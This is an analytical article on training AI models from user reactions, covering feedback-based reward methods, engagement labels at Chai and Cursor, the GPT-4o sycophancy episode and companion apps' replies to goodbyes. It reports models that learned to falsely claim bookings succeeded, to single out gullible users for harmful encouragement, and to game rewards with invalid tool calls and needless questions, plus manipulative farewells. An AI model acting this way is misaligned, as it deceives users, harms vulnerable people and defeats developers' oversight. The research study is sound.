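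The same person can also be frank about one thing and guarded about another. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants said he could tell ChatGPT things he wouldn't want to tell anyone, but he also warned people to tell it only what is "socially acceptable". He may have been willing to share embarrassing worries but not anything that could get him into trouble.

### Why the number of unsent prompts remains unknown

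A survey of concern can't show how many prompts people withhold, because worried people may send everything and unworried people may leave things out.

Counting the people who say they discuss a topic with an assistant doesn't reveal how many questions they withhold either. Suppose 100 people each have two health questions, send one and withhold the other. A survey would find that all of them discuss health with the assistant. It would find the same if each person had only one question and sent it, even though nothing was withheld.

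A developer also can't use Kaleva and colleagues' study to estimate how often people withhold information. Fifteen of 18 people in the study did so, but someone who once left out her age counts the same as someone who withholds a question every week. To estimate a rate, researchers would need people to note each question when it occurs to them and record whether they sent it. Even then, some would leave out the questions that embarrass them most.

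Interviews with chatbot users also exclude people who avoid chatbots entirely, and some users won't give interviews. One person who qualified for Zhang and colleagues' study withdrew because they were concerned about sharing sensitive data.

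## Training studies that turn user reactions into rewards

Developers can't count the questions people never send, but they have millions of replies that people typed after reading an answer. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models on such replies. The groups disagree about how to interpret a reply and how much a model can learn from one.

### From a reply to a training signal

Each data point consists of the conversation so far, the assistant's response, and the user's next message. A user who sends four messages provides three data points, because no message follows the last response.

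Next, a language model classifies each reaction. Liu and colleagues use one category for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. Other studies classify reactions differently. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats "Could you provide more details?" as a sign of dissatisfaction. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest, and so as mild approval. Someone who asks for more details about a diagnosis may have found the answer too thin or may have become interested in the subject, and the same message could lower the answer's reward in one study and raise it in the other.

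The simplest way to use the labels is to make praised responses more probable and criticised ones less probable. Peng and colleagues instead train a reward model on four grades, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The model estimates the probability that a response deserves more than each of the lower grades, and its score is

*R* = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

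If those probabilities are 90, 60 and 10 percent, the response scores 2.6.

Both approaches reduce a complaint to a number. To use what the complaint says, a developer can have a model rewrite the response and train on the new version. *WildFeedback* asks GPT-4 to summarise what the user wanted, such as direct and concise answers, and to write a better response with that summary as an instruction. Training then favours the new response over the one that drew the complaint. Because some users want harmful things, the researchers add an instruction that the response should be safe.

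Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither labels nor rewrites. They give the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word, or piece of a word, in the answer it follows:

*A* = log P(word, given the request and the next message) − log P(word, given the request alone)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the answer. Training makes words with a positive *A* more likely and words with a negative *A* less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for only "yes" or "no" to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the model gave the comma after "yes" a probability of 40 percent, and the complaint lowers this to 4 percent. *A* is then −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to continue past "yes". Training need not penalise the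 "yes" itself, whereas a single low score for the whole answer would.

### Is the content of a complaint useful?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a complaint's content is useful beyond showing that the user was unhappy. They took responses that had drawn negative feedback and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each, one from the user's request alone and one from the request, the original response and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of replacements or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time.

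They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Reward praised responses, penalise criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
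| Imitate replacements for random responses, written from the request alone | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Imitate replacements for criticised responses, written from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Imitate replacements for criticised responses, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint produced the best scores on the short questions. On the long ones, it did worse than ignoring the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than before the training. Mistral improved even when the researchers chose the responses at random, so its large gains came mainly from imitating a stronger model.

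Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess wishes the user hasn't stated. This could help with a vague question but hurt with a long, precise one, where the model should do exactly what the user asked. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan. A model trained to give a vegan recipe in reply to the first message would satisfy that person but puzzle most others who ask for a pasta recipe.

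Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use that pasta example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* to explain why they removed complaints that reflect only personal taste. They argue that feedback works well but that the usual way of grading answers hides its benefits.

Their first experiment used errors they had planted. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, with good answers from OpenAI's o3, and had a model spoil each answer in four ways: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing one name or number with another, or reversing a logical condition. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each spoiled answer, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

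The second experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better of the two revisions of each answer, or a tie, without labels showing which revision had used the complaint. The last column below covers only cases where the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Errors | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
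|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted | Small | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The 34 percent is about what a judge would achieve by picking at random from "first", "second" and "tie". The same judge almost always caught a planted error when it compared the original answer with a nearly identical copy containing the error. Revisions differ from the original in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that those written without feedback made more changes to style, such as tone and formatting. They conclude that the judge favours such changes and misses errors that a similar model couldn't find without help.

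The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. The researchers compared samples of the automated checks with human annotations and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. If two raters each call 70 percent of revisions fixed, they will agree 58 percent of the time by chance. In that case, a kappa of 0.81 would mean 92 percent agreement, and 0.24 would mean 68 percent. The real sample had only 63 usable cases, and kappa can be low when most cases belong in one category, but the automated check still needs more validation.

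Even a reliable check would favour the revisions made with feedback, because it tests whether the revision did what the user's complaint requested, and the model making those revisions had been given that complaint. The comparison is fair when the researchers planted the error and know the complaint is correct. But a real user may be mistaken, and a revision that adopts her mistake could then count as a success. The 34 percent also depends on the check, so the judge may sometimes have been right to reject an answer labelled as fixed. The 55 percent for planted errors is better evidence that automated judges overlook real improvements.

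*WildFeedback* independently supports that claim. When GPT-4 compared responses without a list of what the user had asked for, it often chose the ordinary response over the one tailored to the user. It chose the tailored response much more often when it had the list.

This weakens Liu and colleagues' negative result but doesn't overturn it. They also relied on automated grading, and in a direct comparison on conversations from LMSYS-Chat, the replacement written with the complaint won only 19 percent of the time. This rose to 48 percent when the grading model also received the complaint, so feedback gave no advantage even when the grader knew what the user wanted. The two groups also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues never trained a model, and showed only that a model can use a complaint to repair the answer that prompted it. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on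 such repairs made models better at answering other people's questions.

Some complaints help a model more than others. In the experiment with planted errors, telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised the share it fixed by about 10 percentage points. Identifying the problem raised it by 17, and explaining how to fix the problem raised it by 32. A thumbs-down gives about as much information as saying only that the answer was wrong.

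### Reinforcement learning from user conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat conversations in two ways. Both start with a "persona", a summary of a user's preferences that a language model writes from that user's earlier chats. A persona might include a preference for answers with statistics.

In the first method, the model rewrites a response using the user's complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the original. In the second method, which doesn't need a complaint, the model writes 64 responses to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and training favours the highest-scoring response over the lowest.

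To avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models, the researchers kept the users' messages and replaced the original responses with new ones that Llama wrote to fit around them. A user's complaint about a ChatGPT answer may therefore follow a Llama answer that she never saw and that doesn't have the fault she complained about.

The researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users for testing. OpenAI's o3 compared Llama's responses with ChatGPT's original ones and judged which the user would prefer. Llama won 32.5 percent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 percent after training on rewrites that used complaints. When it rewrote the same responses without seeing the complaints, it reached 46.3 percent after training. Most of the gain was therefore possible without the complaints, which added nearly six points.

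On two standard tests that involve no particular user, models trained with complaints scored at most about one point higher than models trained without them. This fits the pasta example, because what a complaint reveals about one person is most useful for answering that person again. Ten people each judged 50 responses and preferred the trained models to the original Llama nearly three-quarters of the time. They were judging on behalf of other people, so this is stronger evidence that the models improved in general than that the original users would have been happier.

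The method also depended heavily on filtering. The researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training on complaints added 23 and 18 points on their user-based and standard tests with these filters, but only about three without them. Which complaints were used in training therefore depended on a reward model built from conventional preference data. If such models share the blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, the filter may remove some of the most useful corrections.

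Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The users in that experiment were simulated. They pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution and were always right because human experts had already marked the errors.

### Later methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every test they ran. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, and from 62.5 to 63.3 percent on a test of knowledge. These gains are better evidence than a judge's preference, because neither test needs a judge to choose the more appealing answer. When the conversations were chosen at random rather than for containing feedback, some of the gains shrank, and performance on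 hard mathematics and coding requests fell slightly.

Peng and colleagues found that a few wrong labels can badly distort a reward model. Users often complain when an assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request, so a reward model trained on their reactions learns to score refusals low. The researchers identified 572 such complaints among about 186,000 examples, or 0.3 percent, and corrected the labels. This raised the rate at which their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. But the corrected model sometimes overvalued refusals. On harmless requests, its accuracy at preferring the helpful answer fell from 97 to 72 percent.

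*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates a personal assistant while people are using it. After each user message, a second model rates the previous response as good, bad or neither, treating a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction. If the message contains a correction, the second model also turns it into a hint for training. In tests, the assistant learned the preferences of a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher after an average of about ten sessions, compared with 14 using only the ratings and about 30 using only the hints. The simulated student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, and asked for a revision whenever one did. Real users give less dependable feedback, since some would fix the formatting themselves or give up.

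### Learning which users to manipulate

Even a perfectly accurate record of users' reactions can be a bad training target, because a model can improve the reactions without improving its help. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama 3 8B, which had already undergone safety training, converse with simulated users. They then trained it on the conversations that received especially positive or negative ratings, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

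In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and they gave high ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to play down the risks when people were considering something harmful.

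The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2 percent rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The model learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. An average satisfaction score would not have revealed the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed it, as the model trained with 2 percent of such users scored the same on them as before training.

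Two remedies largely failed:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Mix conventional safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data | Harmful behaviour fell little, but the models looked safer on standard tests |
| Have another model remove harmful conversations before training | Harmful behaviour often fell, but the booking assistant learned a subtler tactic |

After the second remedy, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If a user drops her request after such a remark, the training has partly caused her decision, even though she appears to have simply changed her mind. A system that learned from that decision would treat the assistant's failure as her preference.

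The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers wrote the rules by which simulated users gave ratings, and admit that the setting where people were considering something harmful was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old. Newer models might be less likely to learn manipulation, or might learn more effective tactics, and we can't tell which from the 2024 results.

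OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 showed that a reward based on real users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used assistant, though it didn't establish that the model targeted vulnerable people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can introduce false information into a model's answers to everyone. In that case users manipulate the model, the reverse of what happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

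### Users who do not reply

Methods that learn from users' replies get no training signal from a user who leaves after one answer. The table compares how three of these methods treat different reactions.

| What the user does next | Jin and colleagues, using rewrites | Peng and colleagues | Kleine Buening and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what was wrong | Favour a rewrite over the original | Give a low grade | Lower the probability of the words the message counts against |
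| Changes the subject | Treat it as a new request, not feedback | Usually discard the example | Change almost nothing, or slightly reinforce the answer |
| Leaves | No example | No example | No example |

Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations and dropped about 6,000 that consisted of a single request and answer. Dropping them is more cautious than labelling those answers as failures, but it still affects what the model learns. Suppose 100 people ask the same question and get a short answer. Seventy are satisfied and leave, ten find it too long and leave, and twenty ask for more detail. Only those twenty conversations remain in the training data, so training would tend to lengthen an answer that seventy people liked and ten already found too long.

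*WildFeedback* acknowledges this bias. It reports signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in only 5,447, and recommends collecting more feedback from satisfied and neutral users. Recruiting a wider range of people also helps. Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both got better results with data from many users than with the same amount from fewer users, although the additional users still had to reply.

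Two methods do let a user's silence affect the reward. One is the correction by Wang and colleagues, which counts an uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked.

Jin and colleagues' second method scores new responses using the persona, so it can learn from a request that received no reply, but it never uses the user's departure as evidence. The researchers also kept only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback, which would have excluded anyone who always left without comment.

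The persona is also incomplete if the user censors herself. If a woman asks an assistant about recipes and spreadsheets but never about her debts, her persona will include cooking and spreadsheets but not the debts. The reward model will then favour responses that suit this persona, and neither method can create a training example from the debt question she decided not to type.

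## Products trained on acceptance, rejection and departure

Some companies train on cases where users leave without replying, which reply-based methods leave out. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters such as friends, mentors and fictional figures, published the clearest early example.

### Departure as a label

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company labelled its chatbot's responses without paying anyone to judge them. A response counts as good if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it, and as bad otherwise. The researchers tried values of *K* from 1 to 8 and found no benefit beyond 2.

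Suppose a chat contains six responses and *K* is 2. The user sends two messages after the fourth response, one after the fifth and none after the sixth, so the program labels the first four responses good and the last two bad, regardless of their content. It labels the sixth bad even if that response ended a story exactly as the user wanted, and the second good even if it insulted her and she spent the rest of the chat arguing. The rule also makes no allowance for good abandonment, though people who came to be entertained probably have less reason to leave satisfied after one answer.

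The company's data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot response. A small reward model learned to predict the labels. The chatbot wrote four responses to each message, and the app displayed the one the reward model scored highest. Irvine and colleagues tested this by randomly giving some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. The reward model lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent.

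In a separate test, the researchers followed new users for 30 days to measure retention, the share who were still using the chatbot on a given day. They compared the departure label with one based on the app's retry button, which users press to get a different response. The table shows changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
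|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 percent increase means 130 were. The departure label produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. A user who presses retry has rejected a particular response, but a user may leave for an unrelated reason, such as going to bed. So even for a company that wanted only engagement, departure was not the best single signal.

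The same paper contains direct evidence that people leave for reasons unrelated to what a chatbot writes. Adding a one-second delay to responses shortened conversations by 3 percent, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 percent. A company that used the departure label during a week when its servers were slow would mark down some responses because of the delay.

Star ratings gave different results again. The app asked users to rate 5 percent of responses, and 84 percent of those ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2 percent, well within the margin of error. One trained to predict at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7 percent. Avoiding responses that people disliked apparently kept them talking longer than choosing ones they rated highly.

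The company assigned users at random, so these tests are good evidence that the reward models changed what people did. They don't show that people were better off, because the departure label was designed to produce longer conversations, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a visit can grow longer while its value to the user falls.

Retention is somewhat better evidence, because people have some reason to stop using an app that wastes their time. But a lonely person might return to a chatbot every night instead of seeing friends. Irvine and colleagues did not measure how users felt afterwards or what they would otherwise have done. Their stated aim was to build entertaining chatbots that keep people engaged, and their results can show only whether they succeeded at that.

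### When a coding assistant should suggest nothing

Accepting a suggestion shows a user's preference more clearly than continuing a chat does, but not accepting one is as ambiguous as leaving. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained on both. *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* (The Information) reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build, though the company's research posts use the older name.

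Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit while she works, and she accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Since wrong suggestions are distracting, it has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she doesn't, and 0 if it shows nothing. If *p* is the probability that she will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

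0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its reward will make suggestions that are at least that likely to be accepted. In effect, the company has decided that one accepted suggestion is worth three distractions. The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of making more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

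The model varies its behaviour, and training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. This requires users' reactions to the current version of the model, so the company repeatedly releases an update and collects new data. Each cycle takes between one and a half and two hours.

Suppose a programmer would accept 40 percent of the model's suggestions for a certain kind of code if she read them. The expected reward for showing one is 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15, so the model should show them. But half the time she is concentrating and keeps typing without looking, so she accepts only 20 percent, and the expected reward falls to 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The model learns to show nothing for this kind of code, even when she has time to read a suggestion, although the quality of its suggestions hasn't changed.

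A model that could detect when the programmer was concentrating would wait until she was free, then earn +0.15 for each suggestion. Without that information, showing nothing is the best policy, because it earns 0 instead of −0.05. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the programmer, not the code.

The mistake will also be hard to detect. If the model shows her no suggestions, she can't accept any, so the log will contain no evidence that she would now welcome them. Some randomness in the model's behaviour would still produce an occasional suggestion, but training makes these rarer. Reactions from other programmers might correct the error, unless those programmers also concentrate on the same kind of code. That is quite possible, because people tend to concentrate when code is difficult.

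The numbers above are invented, but an earlier study of GitHub Copilot suggests that a programmer's state of mind matters a great deal to whether they accept a suggestion. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), 21 programmers looked back over 1,096 suggestions and chose from a list of 12 states to describe what they had been doing at the time. Copilot's log counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer kept typing. A model given only the code and the suggestion predicted their decisions with 61.9 percent accuracy, which rose to 83.6 percent when the programmer's state was added. Because the programmers described their states afterwards, some descriptions may partly reflect the decision itself, which would exaggerate the improvement. Even so, a log that omits the programmer's state appears to leave out much of the reason for a rejection.

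Mozannar and colleagues add that a rejected suggestion may still be useful. For example, a programmer might take the idea from a suggestion but type her own version, and the log would record the suggestion as a failure.

Using acceptance as the reward can also favour suggestions that are too short. If a model proposes ten lines of code, the first line is more likely to be right than all ten, so offering only that line is more likely to win acceptance. The researchers tested this with correct solutions to 164 Python problems. They trained a model on Copilot users' decisions and had it score every possible opening of each solution, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the complete answer. When they assumed the programmer had already written at least one line, the highest-scoring suggestion fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40,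 it was a single token. Cursor's real reward takes account of size, which may reduce this problem.

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Whatever the original acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions would barely change, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 200, the new one would make 790 and programmers would accept 25.6 percent of them, or 202. The number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 800 to 588.

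So the model apparently removed many distractions without reducing the amount of help people accepted. This impressive result counts against the fear that the new model shows too little overall. But the total could hide a loss for some programmers or some kinds of code if gains elsewhere offset it. The result also doesn't establish that the accepted code was good.

In an independent reproduction of the method, RLinf reports that a small completion model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. But its developers had too few real users to learn from, so they used a language model's scores instead. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether a suggestion that goes unaccepted for ten seconds was bad.

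Suggesting too much can also drive users away. The developer Changkun describes on his blog how he gradually stopped using Cursor without ever deciding to. Completions interrupted his thinking, and generating more code often left him with more to review. This is one person's experience, but it shows why Cursor's reward penalizes unwanted suggestions. It also shows how little a company may learn when it loses a user, since he just opened another editor more often until that became his habit.

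### What a fall in complaints can mean

Cursor also has a coding agent, Composer, that carries out larger tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Companies usually train such agents in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they also trained Composer 1.5 on responses from real users. Simulation has remained important, however. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes training the next version with large-scale reinforcement learning that closely imitates the real Cursor environment.

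The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. After the agent was trained on user responses, its edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent's replies also arrived 10.3 percent faster. The faster replies may explain some of the improvement in users' reactions, since people in the Chai experiment behaved differently when the same chatbot was a second slower.

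During training, Composer learned two ways to avoid a negative reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which the agent issues to read files or run commands. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

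In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage needless ones, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The developers noticed the drop while monitoring and changed the reward.

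Both cases are forms of reward hacking in which the model exploited missing data. The developers had assumed that an example with a broken call carried no information and that an absent edit was harmless. Training the model on these assumptions made failures more likely to go missing from the data. The same could happen with users who give up. If a company excludes everyone who leaves without replying, the model is penalized less for a response that makes an unhappy user leave than for one that makes her complain.

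Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work will notice that something is wrong, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is reasonable for programmers who stay and complain, and the company did catch both problems. It is weaker for people who say nothing, and the company credits its monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the needless questions.

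Suppose Composer gives 200 poor responses in 1,000, and half of the users who receive one complain. The log then contains 100 complaints, and a fall of 3.13 percent leaves about 97. That could mean that Composer gave only 194 poor responses and half the users still complained, or equally that it still gave 200 but about three fewer users bothered to complain, lowering the complaint rate to 48.4 percent.

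The rise in edits that stayed in the code makes the second explanation less likely, because a programmer who gives up on the agent often deletes or rewrites its work. But this measure can also mislead, since bad code stays in place if the programmer abandons the project or never finds the fault.

Amplitude, a company that sells analytics software, reports that the people who returned most often to an AI product in its data also had the most negative experiences, because they demanded more of it. Good sessions strongly predicted that new users would stay, but session quality was almost unrelated to whether established users came back. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a company could reduce complaints by losing its most demanding customers, and an established user's return would be poor evidence that the last session went well. The figures come from Amplitude's own data and show only a correlation.

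Developers also disagree about what it means when a user moves on without comment. Describing how it evaluates its agent, Cursor calls moving on to the next feature a "strong signal" that the agent did its job, and pasting in an error report a reliable signal that it did not. The labelling rules in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, are more cautious. They treat a new, unrelated request as neutral. They do the same for a message like "Okay, next step", because "okay" may be only a transition. Without explicit praise, a message counts as positive only if the user accepts the result or visibly builds on it, for instance by calling a function that the assistant wrote.

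Cursor's reading is more plausible for code than for casual chat, because a new feature often depends on the previous one working. Still, the programmer may have fixed the fault herself or dropped the feature. The cautious rule seems safer for training, because a model trained to make people move on could learn to increase the share who do so unhappily. A company can still use the measure to compare two versions of its agent if that share is about the same in both groups.

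### Ratings from the people who vote

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons avoid some of this guesswork, but most people press neither. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model markedly more flattering, is the best-documented case of what can happen when a company gives more weight to the people who use these buttons.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users. It says thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, it believes that the new reward based on these data, together with other changes in the update, weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

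A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These are the combined scores:

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Between the last two rows, training switches from reinforcing honesty to reinforcing flattery, although neither answer has changed and the primary reward still makes up more than half of the total. Several changes that are harmless separately can cause this switch when combined. OpenAI reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

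The bias could be stronger if users who dislike an answer rate it less often than users who like it, as with the film whose fans rated it more often than its detractors did. If 300 of 1,000 readers enjoy a flattering answer and the other 700 find it hollow, but 10 percent of the first group press thumbs-up and only 1 percent of the second press thumbs-down, the answer gets 30 thumbs-up and 7 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 81 percent. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, but it has not published the figures that would show whether anything like this occurred.

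OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. In the small trial, it examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. If ratings reward flattery during training, ratings from another group of users are unlikely to expose the problem. The release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted users' positive reactions more and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

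OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who presses thumbs-up when the model praises her business plan may lose money on it months later, but by then she is unlikely to go back and change her vote.

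After the episode, the company said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking one, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. These measures reduce the company's dependence on votes, and volunteers who write comments can explain what bothers them. But the measures don't reveal what people who never vote think.

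### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Some users say goodbye before leaving a conversation, but most don't. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched for about 60 farewell expressions in conversations with three chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those with two more recent companions. They were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in more than half of the longest ones.

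The researchers then examined how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving. Two people classified the 1,200 replies, judging a reply manipulative if it used emotional pressure or temptation to keep the user there, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
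|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4 percent. Flourish, which had no such replies, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Because a language model wrote the users' messages, the audit measures how the apps respond to a typical goodbye after a short chat. It doesn't measure how often real users receive such replies, since most don't say goodbye and many have much longer histories with their companions.

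To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They later received a small payment for any extra time, but didn't know this when they decided. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

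The table shows each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit, along with the average results of the two experiments. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, partly because a reply could use several tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in audit | Further messages | Seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
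| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

Another 3 percent of the manipulative replies ignored the farewell, a tactic that the researchers did not test.

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Anger led people to send more messages but didn't explain the extra time they spent, perhaps because they were writing brief objections. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent responded politely.

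Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with an ordinary goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after either length of conversation, and it raised curiosity but not enjoyment. However, the experiments lasted minutes, and participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than someone who needed to be elsewhere.

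The hint is the most troubling result for a company that learns from behaviour. It produced by far the most extra messages, and people who read it were no more likely to say they would quit than those who read a neutral goodbye. A developer who monitored engagement and cancellations might see only an improvement. With the more aggressive tactics, the developer would at least have a warning, because people reported a much stronger intention to leave the app.

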